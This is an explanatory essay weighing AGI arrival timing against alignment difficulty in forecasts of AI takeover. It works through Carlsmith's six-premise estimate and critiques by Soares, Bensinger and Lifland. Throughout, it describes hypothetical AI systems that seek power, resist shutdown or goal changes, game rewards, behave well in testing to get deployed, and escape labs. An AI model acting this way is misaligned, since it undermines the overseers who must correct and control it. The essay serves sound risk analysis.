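# Does the risk of AI takeover depend more on when AGI arrives or on how hard alignment is?

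## What the question asks

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control that humanity did not choose to give them and cannot take back. People who study this possibility disagree about how likely it is. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) found a small group that treats human extinction as the default result of advanced AI, others who think catastrophe is unlikely but deserves serious attention, and others who doubt that the risk is even that large. These estimates depend largely on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and how hard it is to build AGI systems that do not seek power against human wishes.

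### Takeover, AGI and misalignment

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith prefers the phrase "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated coup. In his version, AI systems that have gone rogue end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Many AIs could reach that position without a common plan, while fighting and trading with one another. Voluntary transfers of power don't count. A government that hands its courts to AI systems that behave as intended hasn't lost control in this sense, though the transfer would make it easier for AIs to seize power later.

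AGI is an AI system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, but exact definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% with the kinds of test psychologists give people. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI lab DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing in part that human cognition isn't general either, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

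A forecast such as "AGI by 2035" means little unless the forecaster defines AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and the field has no generally accepted test. Musser talked to researchers on both sides for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had already announced AGI in 2023, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, still doesn't apply the term to systems that need the whole internet to learn.

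Carlsmith (2021) mostly avoids the term AGI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the report behind much of the later debate. He instead forecasts "APS systems", AI systems that have advanced capability at tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and understand how having power over people would affect those plans. Such a system could exist before AGI. The arrival date is the year in which it first becomes possible and affordable to build AGI, or an APS system where a source uses that threshold.

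Carlsmith calls an AI's behaviour misaligned when its designers did not intend it and the fault lies in the system's objectives. An AI that trades shares and misjudges a price has made a mistake, but it isn't misaligned. An AI that runs an electricity grid is misaligned if flawed objectives lead it to supply one town and neglect another in certain storms. It may do a lot of harm, but it isn't trying to get more computers or stop the engineers from overruling it. Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour in which the system tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. Carlsmith thinks this kind of misalignment is the most likely to end in existential catastrophe, because the system would resist efforts to stop it, whereas a hazard like nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist.

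Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build capable systems that do not seek power in this way, compared with building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. The comparison matters because a very hard technical problem could do little damage if every failed attempt were so obviously dangerous that no company would release it. A milder problem could be worse if the failures looked like successes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, emphasizes that developers may find it hard to be sure, before they deploy an agent, that they have given it the values they wanted. He also says it is currently unclear whether alignment will turn out to be hard.

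### Why power helps with most goals

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives an early and much-quoted argument, the instrumental convergence thesis, for why a system built to do something harmless might seek power. An agent with a goal that extends some way into the future is more likely to achieve it if the agent is still around to work on it. So it has a reason to stay around, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, since a future self with a different goal would stop working on the present one. Money can be useful for the same kind of reason. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only aim is to prove mathematical theorems, which could hire research assistants or pay for more computers to search for proofs. Because people can switch such a system off or take its computers away, it has a reason to seek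 power over them, even if it is neither malicious nor conscious.

A small experiment shows the same logic emerging from training. OpenAI had two teams of AIs play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps, and rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight. The hiders learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith cites the result but cautions that the setting was very simple, that it is unclear how much planning the AIs did, and that the trainers weren't trying to discourage them from grabbing resources.

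The argument is that an AI would have a reason to seek power, but other reasons may outweigh it. In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that his earlier work left the idea too amorphous, and he lists what else has to hold. The AI must make plans, and those plans must drive what it does. It must care about outcomes over a long enough period to acquire power and then use it; a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains little by hacking into extra machines. Going rogue must also look better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative. He compares the AI to an employee with a 50% chance of getting away with stealing $10 million. The money would be useful to her whatever she wants, but she may also like her job, dislike lying and fear arrest. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases his main objection on the difference between finding power useful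 and pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney partly defends the thesis. He finds that one often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its goals, but that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Multiplying and adding

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The product rule says that the chance of both A and B is the chance of A times the chance of B given A:

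P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose you get soaked on the way home only if it rains and you have no umbrella. The chance of rain is 30%. You check the forecast, so you leave your umbrella at home on 70% of all days but only 20% of rainy ones. The chance of getting soaked is 30% × 20%, or 6%. Multiplying by 70%, the figure for all days, would give 21%, more than three times the correct answer.

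The soaking fits a conjunctive model, in which several things must all happen. Missing a train fits a disjunctive model, in which any one of several things is enough. The alarm may fail, the bus may be late, or you may lose your keys. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, you catch the train with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and miss it with probability 27%. The chance of missing it would be 30% if no two of these problems ever happened together, and 10% if all three always did. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, a conjunctive risk can never exceed the probability of its least likely condition, and a disjunctive risk can never fall below that of its most likely one. Real disasters mix the two, for example when either C1 and C2 together, or C3 alone, would be enough.

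Whether a model is conjunctive or disjunctive also depends on which outcome it describes. If any one of several failures leads to takeover, then survival requires avoiding all of them, so a disjunctive model of takeover is a conjunctive model of survival. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes pessimists as treating survival as conjunctive and optimists as treating it as disjunctive. It also matters whether the model covers one AGI project or all of them. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that catastrophe from any particular project requires several things to go wrong and is fairly unlikely, but that the risk from all projects over time is disjunctive, and so higher.

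Forecasts of takeover usually come with a cut-off date, the year by which takeover has or hasn't happened. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so the possible arrival years don't overlap and their contributions simply add:

P(takeover by the cut-off) = sum, over each year t up to the cut-off, of P(AGI arrives in t) × P(takeover by the cut-off, given arrival in t)

The last factor is the conditional risk for that year. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with a conditional risk of 40%, and a 30% chance of arriving later but before the cut-off, with a conditional risk of 20%.

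| AGI arrives | Chance | Conditional risk | Takeover | No takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten years | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Later, before the cut-off | 30% | 20% | 6% | 24% |
| Not before the cut-off | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | | 26% | 74% |

Treating the risk without AGI as zero assumes that nothing short of AGI could take over. Conditional risk is broader than alignment difficulty because it also depends on correction, meaning that people, or AI systems working for them, notice misaligned power-seeking and stop it before it becomes permanent. Someone could think alignment is very hard and still give a low conditional risk because they expect failures to be noticed and stopped in time.

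### Three meanings of "depends mainly on"

"The risk depends mainly on X" can mean that X is the main reason forecasters differ, that one forecaster's hope of survival rests mainly on X, or that changing X would change the risk most. People switch between these meanings, and the answer can differ for each.

One way to read the question is whether timing or alignment difficulty explains more of the disagreement between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving before the cut-off and a 50% risk of takeover if it does, for a total risk of 45%. Another gives 60% and 2%, for a total of 1.2%. Their totals differ by a factor of 37.5, which is a factor of 1.5 from arrival multiplied by a factor of 25 from conditional risk. Conditional risk therefore explains most of their disagreement. With other numbers, arrival could easily explain most of it.

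Suppose a pessimist puts the chance that AGI arrives before the cut-off at 70%, and the risk of takeover if it does at 95%. Her overall risk of takeover is then 66.5%. Of the remaining 33.5%, 30 points come from worlds where AGI hasn't arrived by the cut-off and only 3.5 from worlds where it has arrived and people kept control. Nearly nine-tenths of her chance of avoiding takeover by the cut-off therefore comes from AGI arriving later. Yet if she meets an optimist who shares her view of the date, they disagree only about what happens after arrival. She can truthfully say that the risk depends mainly on timing, if she means where her own chance of avoiding takeover comes from, and that it depends mainly on alignment, if she means why her estimate differs from the optimist's.

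A table of conditional probabilities doesn't establish what would cause the risk to change. In the worked case, moving 20 points of probability from early arrival to late arrival cuts the total risk from 26% to 22%, while halving both conditional risks cuts it to 13%. But the forecaster may have given late arrival a lower risk because it would be evidence of other things, perhaps that progress had been gradual or that governments had become cautious. A deliberate delay wouldn't necessarily bring about those conditions. It would lower the conditional risk only if people used the time well or something else improved in the meantime. The percentages also don't show which change would be easier to achieve.

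The cut-off date can also change the answer. If the pessimist's cut-off is five years away and she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by then, her total risk is 9.5%, even if she still puts the risk of takeover given AGI at 95%. Almost all of her chance of avoiding takeover by that date comes from AGI not having arrived. If the cut-off is so far away that AGI is certain to arrive before it, the arrival date can matter only by making the conditional risk higher in some years than in others. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see the answer, and he noted that a later date would raise his estimate. A delay that only pushes AGI past the cut-off lowers the forecast risk without making anyone safer in the long run.

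### Arrival and the speed of what follows

The arrival date is also different from the speed of progress after arrival. Bales and colleagues discuss the "Singularity Hypothesis", on which human-level AI unlocks rapid further progress, ending in systems far more capable than any human. That hypothesis is about what follows AGI, whenever it arrives. AGI might arrive in 2028 and improve gradually for fifteen years, or arrive in 2045 and far surpass people within months. In the formula, speed is part of the conditional risk. Carlsmith thinks fast progress makes it more plausible that a single system gets far enough ahead to take over very easily. Such a system would have little reason to fear failure, and could probably find some way to take over that was consistent with its scruples. Slower progress gives people more chances to correct problems.

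A forecaster's definition of AGI determines whether the coming years count as before or after its arrival. Someone who agrees with Huang that AGI has already arrived gives arrival a probability of 100%. The sum then has only one term, and everything still uncertain, including how fast the systems of 2026 improve, counts as conditional risk. Someone who uses Bach's standard counts the same years as time before arrival. These two forecasters could expect the same events and still give opposite answers about what the risk depends on.

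## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and its three-step version

Carlsmith's 2021 report is the standard conjunctive model of AI takeover, the one that other authors tend to place their own views against. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), for instance, has an appendix that matches its claims to his premises. There are six of these, and each has a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true. The product rule therefore applies, and multiplying them gives his estimate for 2070:

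65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

| By 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
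| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises describe a takeover, and the sixth is a judgement about how bad one would be. Carlsmith's estimate for takeover alone is therefore 5.4%, though the difference from his six-premise estimate hardly matters at this level of precision.

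### Whether anyone builds the systems

APS is short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Carlsmith counts a system as advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning agentically unless it produces the plan to further some objective of its own. Several simpler programs can together form an APS system. One might propose strategies for a company, another predict the earnings from each, and a third estimate whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. Carlsmith warns that because the standard for APS is lower than for AGI, some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even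 in large numbers. That is a reason for lower probabilities at later steps of the estimate.

Carlsmith gives 65% to such systems becoming possible and affordable by 2070. He bases this number on expert opinion, his own judgement and investigations by colleagues at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, and doesn't argue for it in the report. One of those colleagues, Ajeya Cotra, had built a model that starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. Her model gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. A 2017 survey of experts was much less helpful, because the median answers to similar-sounding questions about machines taking over human work by 2066 ranged from 3% to over 50%, depending on the framing. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought a figure under 10% would be weirdly confident. He invites readers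 with other forecasts to substitute their own numbers.

The second premise, at 80%, is that there will be strong incentives to build these systems. Carlsmith uses "incentives" in an unusually wide sense. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he says there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, developers might end up with agentic planners because training one general planner is the cheapest way to automate many jobs. Planning might also emerge in sophisticated systems without anyone intending it. But he puts most weight on the usefulness of agentic planning. Running a company or an experiment means choosing actions by their likely results, often in new situations that leave little room for trial and error.

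Carlsmith withholds the remaining 20% because he distrusts his own intuitions about which tasks need which abilities. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have thought driving required it. Perhaps specialized programs will do most of the valuable work without ever amounting to an APS system.

### What "superficially attractive to deploy" adds

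Carlsmith thinks it will be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever situation it met. Developers mostly can't write an objective into a modern AI system directly. Instead, they reward behaviour that seems to correlate with what they want, and the system may learn to get the reward in some other way. For example, an AI that got points for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Even if developers measure success perfectly, the system may learn the wrong objective. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, a system trained to find the exit may learn to look for green arrows instead. It would then pass every test until someone put the arrow somewhere other than the exit.

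His third premise doesn't require such perfection, because it concerns only the situations a system will meet once people are using it. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Bob doesn't need to share his employer's goals, because the employer pays him for the work, keeps him away from the company's bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. Similar precautions could stop an imperfect AI system from misbehaving, at least until it is good enough at hacking to get into the account anyway.

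The premise also compares safe systems with unsafe ones that are easier to build and still look good enough to use. The unsafe systems have to look good enough because people tend not to use systems that are obviously dangerous. If engineers had never learned to build planes that reliably stay in the air, few people would have died in plane crashes, because few people would have flown. Similarly, a company whose cleaning robots kill customers' cats won't sell many robots.

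A system could look good enough to deploy for several reasons. It might understand what its testers want to see and behave well to get deployed. It might behave well in testing without any deceit, then meet situations the testers never thought of. Or the developers might know about the danger and deploy it anyway because it is so useful. Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine that scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. The arrangement works in the laboratory, but then there is a pandemic, or a rival company starts using chimps, and it becomes harder and harder to refuse them a larger role in the world. This could end badly even if the chimps deceive no one.

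Even so, Carlsmith gives the premise only 40%. By the time people can build APS systems, he thinks, it may not be that hard to remove most of the tendency to seek power, and training hard against any that shows up might help a lot. Active deception is a fairly specific behaviour, requiring a system that cares about being deployed, stands to gain enough from it and doesn't get caught by people looking for it. If systems don't deceive people successfully, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems in advance. Developers also have their own reasons to hold back a doubtful system, including lawsuits, regulation and their own safety. He says he finds this premise much harder to think about than the difficulty of perfect alignment, so the 40% seems to reflect his uncertainty rather than a belief that alignment is easy.

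### From failure to catastrophe

Given the first three premises, Carlsmith puts the chance of high-impact failures at 65%. His threshold is $1 trillion in combined damage from all such systems, in 2021 dollars, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. If those premises hold, people are probably building systems that would seek power if deployed, and some of them are tempted to deploy them. Developers and governments differ widely in caution, and the least careful would put pressure on the rest to keep up. He was pessimistic about international coordination, partly because of the record on climate change. But he also expects "warning shots", incidents in which weaker systems try to seek power and people catch them, so this premise also requires that the world failed to respond well enough to those. The systems may also have limited abilities or short horizons, and almost everyone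 involved would want to avoid a mistake on this scale.

Carlsmith puts the probability of going from there to permanent disempowerment at 40%. A trillion dollars of damage falls far short of ending human control, and an AI that tries to gain power may well fail. It might need money, computers, factories or human helpers, and it would face defenders with their own AI tools. After a serious incident, governments might ban whole classes of system. Carlsmith points out that countries have cut back on nuclear power after accidents and have held off from human cloning. But he thinks a world that has let things get this far is in a dire position. The underlying technical problem may still be unsolved, and a developer who trains a system not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect.

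Carlsmith gives 95% to the last premise, that losing control in this way would be an existential catastrophe, meaning it would drastically reduce the value of the futures that civilization could realistically reach. Someone who expects the AI systems to create a good future themselves could reject this premise. Carlsmith doubts that intelligent systems will converge on good values just because those values are right, but he admits that he hasn't thought about this premise very much. He doesn't assume that humans should keep power forever, but he is concerned about AI systems taking it before people have understood and made the choice to give it up.

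### The three-step version

An appendix to the report restates the argument in fewer steps. Carlsmith added it partly as a check on himself, since people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and then every additional premise lowers the total. He calls this version "shorter negative":

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. Given that, systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but look attractive to deploy: 35%.
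3. Given both, deployed systems of the second kind disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe: 20%.

The product is 4.55%, which he again rounds to 5%.

The second step is almost word for word the old third premise, but its probability has dropped from 40% to 35%. This is because it no longer takes strong incentives for granted. If nobody much wants APS systems, a dangerous one is less likely to look attractive to deploy, so the comparison is less likely to come out badly. The two numbers together imply what he must think about the worlds without strong incentives. Those worlds have a 20% chance and the others 80%, so

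35% = 80% × 40% + 20% × *x*

which makes *x* 15%. In other words, the premise about difficulty is less than half as likely to hold when there isn't much demand for the systems.

The final 20% covers the last three of the original premises: the high-impact failures, their growth into full disempowerment, and the judgement that this is a catastrophe. The original estimates for these multiply to 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 25%. Part of the drop to 20% makes sense because the shorter version also includes a few worlds with weak incentives, where these outcomes are presumably less likely. But even if those worlds carried no risk, the figure would fall only to about 23%. The rest of the gap is probably due to rounding.

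### Where survival comes from

Carlsmith also restated the three steps as ways for things to go well, in case talk of doom was affecting his judgement. The probabilities become 35%, 65% and 80%, and together they give his 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

| How the world avoids this catastrophe by 2070 | Calculation | Share of all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build APS systems affordably in time | 35% | 35 points |
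| They can, but alignment isn't hard enough to matter | 65% × 65% | 42 points |
| It is hard enough, but misaligned systems don't cause a catastrophe | 65% × 35% × 80% | 18 points |
| Total | | 95 points |

The middle row includes some worlds where alignment would be hard if anyone tried, but few people want APS systems. The six-step version counts worlds with weak incentives separately. They account for 13 points, and worlds with strong incentives where the difficulty premise is false account for another 31.

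The table's first row accounts for more than a third of Carlsmith's hope, but that overstates how much depends on AI arriving late, because the row includes worlds where things would have gone fine even if APS systems had arrived. His conditional risk in the three-step version is 35% × 20%, or 7%. If APS systems arrived by 2070 in all the first-row worlds, and the risk there was also 7%, then 32 or 33 of the row's 35 percentage points would still be worlds without catastrophe. The pessimist in the earlier example, who put the conditional risk at 95%, would lose nearly all of her first-row points.

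The same arithmetic shows roughly how much each step matters to his estimate. Making the arrival of APS systems by 2070 certain, with the other two steps unchanged, raises the three-step total from 4.55% to 7%. Making it certain that alignment is hard enough to matter raises the total to 13%. Making catastrophe certain once the first two steps have happened raises it to about 23%, though this step combines three of the original premises and so has more room to rise. In the six-step version, making either difficulty or disempowerment certain gives 13%, and making both certain gives 32%. Real evidence about one step would usually change the probabilities of others too.

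Carlsmith's estimate depends on several premises, including ones about timing and alignment. He thinks AI may well come late, alignment may well be manageable, and people may well stop the systems that go wrong, but he isn't confident of any of these. Of the premises that bear on whether takeover happens, he is most confident in the one about incentives, and he gives even that a one-in-five chance of being wrong. He writes that learning that even one of the six premises was false would make him much less worried, at least about the next half-century. To reach a much higher overall probability, someone would have to disagree with him on several premises, or very strongly on a few.

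### How firmly he holds the number

Carlsmith calls the estimate subjective and unstable, and he thinks the product is too low even on his own assumptions, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. A system might escape from a laboratory that never meant to deploy it, or researchers might build one out of scientific curiosity despite weak demand. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out other kinds of AI catastrophe, including those in which AI systems follow instructions and put the wrong people in charge.

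Carlsmith also tried low and high guesses for the premises, which gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40% in the April 2021 draft. He adds that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The spread seems more informative than the 5%. Because the model multiplies six probabilities, someone slightly more pessimistic than he is across the premises can reach a far higher total. Sampling at random from the range for each premise narrows the spread, but he notes that this misses some of the ways errors in the premises could be correlated.

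He also has broader doubts about the whole exercise. The story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that most such visions of the future turn out wrong. He also notes that the people he discussed the subject with most were friends and colleagues heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers, in a way he describes as hazy.

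The estimate would rise if sufficiently advanced systems arrived, as it would with a later cut-off date. In the six-step version, a reader who is sure that APS systems will be affordable before 2070 would replace the 65% with 100% and get 7.9%. This increase may be too small if the reader expects the systems in 2030 rather than 2060, because that would leave less time for alignment research. Carlsmith remarks that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment, so his 40% for difficulty is partly a judgement about timing.

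### Later estimates

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note has no new numbers for the premises, so it doesn't show what changed his mind. Even certainty about the first premise would have raised the six-step product only to 7.9%, so earlier timelines probably can't explain the whole revision unless they also made him more pessimistic about a later step.

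Carlsmith has since condensed the report into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, written for an Oxford University Press essay collection. rileyharris's *Summary* (2023) sets out its conclusion in three steps: people become able to build powerful agentic systems and may have strong reasons to do so; aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones; and the misaligned systems seek power, perhaps to the point of disempowering humanity. These steps differ slightly from the three in the appendix because they group incentives with timelines. The estimated chance that all of this happens by 2070 is again above 10%.

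Carlsmith gave a more recent figure in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to help the AI company Anthropic decide what character and principles its model Claude should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and he includes Anthropic among the companies that might cause this. The figure is hard to compare with his earlier ones because it has no cut-off date, isn't broken down into premises, and isn't limited to misaligned power-seeking. It is consistent with his estimate having barely changed since 2022 or having risen several-fold.

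In the same essay, Carlsmith writes that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, at a level of misalignment risk that a prudent civilization would accept. He supports coordinated limits on developing it until people understand much better how to do so safely. But he doesn't want everyone concerned about safety to work only on such limits, because many of them are meant to give people more time, and someone has to use that time to learn how to make the systems safe.

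## The view that takeover has many routes and survival few

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, agreed with Carlsmith that the risk of catastrophe by 2070 was at least 5%. He thought it was far higher. Carlsmith answered him almost point by point, and the published version includes both sides. For the three-step version of the argument Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%:

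85% × 95% × 95% ≈ 77%

| How the world avoids this catastrophe by 2070 | Calculation | Share of all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| AGI doesn't arrive in time | 15% | 15 points |
| It arrives, but alignment isn't hard enough to matter | 85% × 5% | 4 points |
| It is hard enough, but misaligned systems don't cause a catastrophe | 85% × 95% × 5% | 4 points |
| Total | | 23 points |

Nearly two-thirds of Soares's hope came from the chance that AGI would arrive later than he expected. When Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if it arrived after 2070, Soares said he would give much better odds but didn't say how much better. If he thought later AGI was just as dangerous, he would have to count 13 or 14 of the 15 points toward eventual takeover. His colleague Rob Bensinger wrote in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that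 AGI was 200 years away. But he also thought the bare minimum of alignment work could easily take more than 50 years.

Soares based his 85% estimate for AGI's arrival partly on how many supposed obstacles AI had already overcome. Fifteen years earlier, people had said that AGI was far off because machines couldn't recognize images, play Go well or write simple programs. By 2021 machines could do all of these, and he found that people had become reluctant to name the next thing AI wouldn't manage. Carlsmith answered that AI still couldn't do a huge number of ordinary human tasks, which people might automate gradually.

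Soares called his numbers quick and dirty, and he suspected that 77% was too low, partly because multiplying the probabilities of several steps tends to give low estimates. Carlsmith asks about APS systems, but Soares had in mind any AI that can reason long and deeply enough to develop technologies with which it could defeat everyone. If only systems that dangerous count, it is less surprising that he expects a misaligned one to be fatal.

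### Too hard to finish in time

Soares's 95% for difficulty means he expects alignment to take longer than the time between the first team getting a sufficiently capable AGI and that team or a rival deploying one. Alignment needn't be harder than anything people have done before. If the gap is one year, a problem that needs three years of work is as deadly as one that needs thirty. In a later post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) illustrates the timescale with a leading group that kept its insights secret and so might have three years, instead of six months, to work out alignment after reaching AGI.

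People could do the work before the gap opens, but Soares thought alignment research had been going badly. He compared hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that new code won't have bugs. He also pointed out that evolution selected humans very hard for reproduction, yet humans invented condoms. Carlsmith didn't find this example especially strong, because it shows little about how hard the problem is for someone deliberately and intelligently trying to avoid that kind of mismatch. He gave some probability to alignment being fairly easy, along the lines of "maybe if you just don't train them to kill you, they won't kill you".

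Soares also doubts that a system has to look very good before someone deploys it. A team might catch its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans stop showing up in tests, which could hide the tendency without removing it. Or a government might be carelessly running a copy of the code, and the developers might decide that releasing their own version is the smaller risk. Carlsmith found the second scenario easy to imagine. In the first, he expected the head of an AI company who saw explicit plans for mass murder to do much more than retrain the system, though he was less sure about subtler signs.

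Carlsmith's main reply to Soares concerned the period before dangerous systems exist. He expected years of work with systems advanced enough to show researchers the real problem, and AI tools to help with the research. He also expected delays between building a system and using it widely. An army wouldn't give the first advanced AI it acquired control of its nuclear weapons, and people took a long time to adopt electricity. Developers would extend a system's reach a little, see what went wrong and take some of that reach back, so he objected to the image of a "big red deploy button" that they press once with their fingers crossed. Any of these steps could be fatal, but how likely that is depends on what people have learned by then.

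AI has so far developed unevenly, which fits Carlsmith's picture better. In 2021 Soares wrote that an AI that was good at proving theorems would already be very close to full AGI. *Import AI 467* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. It also describes AI agents that handled the engineering for two machine-learning projects but wrote papers that the projects' human researchers rejected. Developers are therefore getting practice with systems that are excellent at some work and mediocre at other work.

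That practice helps only as far as its lessons carry over to stronger systems. MIRI's researchers think that an AI's abilities extend to new situations more readily than its good behaviour does. On this view, a system can behave well for years and still go wrong when it starts doing new science, because its developers had no chance to test it on such work. If they are right, the years of experience Carlsmith describes will help much less than he expects.

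### Many developers, any of whom can fail

The gap that Soares describes ends when anyone deploys a dangerous system, so it isn't enough for the first developer to be careful. Bensinger makes this point in a more formal argument, which he wrote after the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether anyone had set out the case for catastrophe as premises and a conclusion. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, defines AGI as AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. Slightly shortened, his premises are:

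1. Without a breakthrough in alignment, an AGI that understands its situation and doesn't value human survival will want to kill everyone if it can.
2. Without such a breakthrough, AGIs won't value human survival.
3. Without a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, developers will make early AGIs powerful enough to kill everyone.
4. If both kinds of breakthrough are very unlikely to come before AGI, then, given the premises above, early AGI will very probably kill everyone.
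5. Both kinds of breakthrough are very unlikely to come before AGI.

He uses "early" to mean within five years of the point when a developer could build AGI in a year. He thinks humanity will very probably destroy itself in that period, perhaps within months.

The number of developers matters to the premise that early AGIs will be powerful enough. Bensinger argues that if some developers can build such systems, many will soon be able to, and some of those will do it. He notes that other groups didn't need ten years to match ChatGPT. Suppose that each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of deploying a system that takes over. The probability that none of them does is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the risk of takeover is about 65%. The risk would be lower if developers copied each other's safety methods, because they would tend to succeed or fail together.

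Bensinger admits that the argument is artificial and that people like him are really persuaded by a collection of evidence. He calls the first three premises "strong defaults" and concedes that a critic could accept each of them but deny that they are jointly strong enough. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be only 73%. The premise that breakthroughs are very unlikely is shakier, because Bensinger only "weakly" predicts that there won't be any. His conclusion could still hold if some breakthroughs came, since they might not be enough. He expects governments to respond badly mainly because he expects AI to improve in sudden jumps, so even his pessimism about politics depends partly on how fast AI improves.

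If one careful developer can't make the world safe by holding back, someone has to stop the others. Soares and Bensinger think the first safe AGI might have to do this itself, in what they call a "pivotal act", or that governments would need to enforce a worldwide halt. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, reached a related conclusion from board games, in which good players steer towards win conditions, positions from which they would be fairly confident of winning. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how likely a particular system is to disempower humanity, when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which no actor will deploy a system that does. In a halfway version of that state, the leading developers might agree to slow down while less dangerous AIs police the rest and a great deal of alignment research goes on.

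Lifland's estimates for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 30%. He worried that people avoid very high probabilities because they sound overconfident, even where the number of actors justifies them. Carlsmith agreed that a state in which nobody deploys such a system matters, and that his report could have said more about it. But he thought "win states" in general were the wrong target for the report, because readers would also have to estimate the chance that people misuse well-behaved AI, that the future turns out mediocre, or that something unrelated to AI goes wrong. Lifland replied that one can leave out those possibilities and still ask which states are stable. That seems logically right to me, but the world could get to 2070 without a takeover and without having reached a stable state. The chance of stability is therefore lower than the chance of surviving until 2070, and a forecaster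 shouldn't substitute one for the other.

### Whether people get a warning they can use

Soares's 95% probability of catastrophe after deployment depends on people failing to learn from smaller disasters. He expects few disasters of the right size to learn from, because he thinks an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage isn't far from one that can kill everyone, and developers might get from one to the other very quickly. He argues that abilities can change abruptly as the quality of thinking improves: he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this, and was considering a higher probability for his own step from large-scale damage to full disempowerment. But he pointed out that most technologies improve gradually, as aeroplanes did after first flying only a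 few hundred feet.

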